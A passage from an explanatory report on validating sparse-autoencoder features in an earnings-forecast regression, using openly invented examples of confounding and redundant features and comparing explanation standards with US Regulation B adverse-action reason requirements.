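The feature passes every step but one, and its label is accurate. But calls with more contract language than other calls of similar length, industry and year don't have better results.

In an invented example, the average call has 10,000 tokens and a sum of 500 for this feature, so $\bar{r}$ is 0.05. Another call has 15,000 tokens and a sum of 780, and $\beta$ is 0.001. Compared with the average call, the feature adds 0.28 to the log-odds, of which 0.25 comes from the length of the call and only 0.03 from unusually frequent contract language. It would therefore be misleading to attribute the good forecast to the company's talk about contracts, and much more accurate to attribute it mainly to the call's length.

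### An invented redundant carrier

Now suppose another researcher asks Gemma about 200 calls in which executives report high warranty costs. These numbers are also invented:

| What the researcher deletes | Average log-odds of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 |
| Feature 4334 | 0.83 |
| The "contracts and agreements" feature | 0.84 |
| Both features | 1.11 |
| Matched pairs of other features | 0.82 |
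| The warranty paragraph, replaced with neutral text | 1.15 |

Deleting 4334 alone changes the log-odds by 0.03, hardly more than a control. Deleting both legal features changes them by 0.31, which is far more than the sum of their separate effects (0.07) and close to the effect of removing the paragraph (0.35). The two features together seem to account for most of the paragraph's effect, so it would be wrong to name either one alone as the reason.

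This still doesn't show that the legal content matters, because high warranty costs are also bad financial news. The researcher could replace the paragraph with one about an equally expensive factory fire and delete both features again. If the log-odds changed by only 0.02, the features' effect would be specific to warranties or contracts. A change of 0.30 would suggest that the features represent bad news about costs in general, and the legal label would be an artefact.

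### How much proof each use needs

An exploratory study doesn't need all eight steps. If the aim is to find ideas about what precedes earnings surprises, steps 1 and 4 would weed out many bad labels and obvious proxies. The remaining features could be reported as hypotheses, since a mistake would only waste the time of whoever tests them next. Presenting them as the reasons for the model's predictions would require more evidence.

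A published claim that the regression relies on contract content needs steps 1 to 3, 5 and 6. Someone who offers the feature to investors as a signal also needs steps 4 and 8. A claim about Gemma's own answer needs every step, but the comparisons in steps 3, 4 and 8 should measure the effect of deletion instead of the association with real surprises. Step 7 matters whenever the claim is about a feature in the language model and not just an input to one regression.

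A claim made to a court, a regulator or a loan applicant is usually about a particular decision, and average results aren't enough to support it. For a forecast about one company, the researcher would have to delete the feature on that company's call, edit the relevant passage and check that each change has the expected effect. Someone with no stake in the result should be able to repeat the whole test, including the steps that failed, using the original thresholds.

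### The benchmark in Regulation B

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders who refuse credit to give applicants the specific reasons or tell them they have a right to those reasons. The rule doesn't apply to earnings forecasts, but it is a useful benchmark for explanations given to people affected by a prediction.

Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason. The CFPB doesn't fix the number of reasons, but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

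The commentary still requires accurate reasons, despite recent changes to related rules. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew separate circulars on refusals based on complex algorithms and on the use of sample forms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. In April 2026 it issued *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, a final rule that changed other parts of the regulation. Under the rule, neutral practices that disproportionately harm a protected group do not create liability under the Act. The rule took effect on 21 July, and a lawsuit seeks to overturn it, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*.

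Suppose a lender used a regression like SAE-FiRE's to score business loan applications. The commentary accepts several ways of choosing the reasons, including finding the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for all applicants. In a linear regression on features, those are the features with the most negative contributions, which are easy to calculate. Describing them accurately would be harder, because the calculation is the same whether feature 4334 responds to warranties or only to the word "warranty", so the lender would need steps 1 and 2. Four reasons might also explain little of a score built from 1,500 small contributions.

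The benchmark is less strict about whether a factor makes sense. A lender must disclose an actual reason such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness. A feature that failed step 4 could therefore still belong in the notice, because the regression did score it. Disclosing the factor doesn't settle whether the lender should use such a proxy. The Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records used in lending decisions can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*.

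*What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) describes a state law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or a new account, and to let them correct mistakes. Disclosing the data is easier than disclosing the reasons for a refusal, because a bank could hand over an applicant's entire file without knowing which sentence lowered the score.

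An approximate label wouldn't meet the federal standard. The regulation's appendix on sample forms, reproduced by CustomsMobile, warns lenders not to tick the closest reason on a list if it isn't the factor they used. A lender that considers only bank references must write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would be too broad. By the same reasoning, a lender would be wrong to give "contract and warranty terms" as the reason if the feature had only counted the word "warranty".
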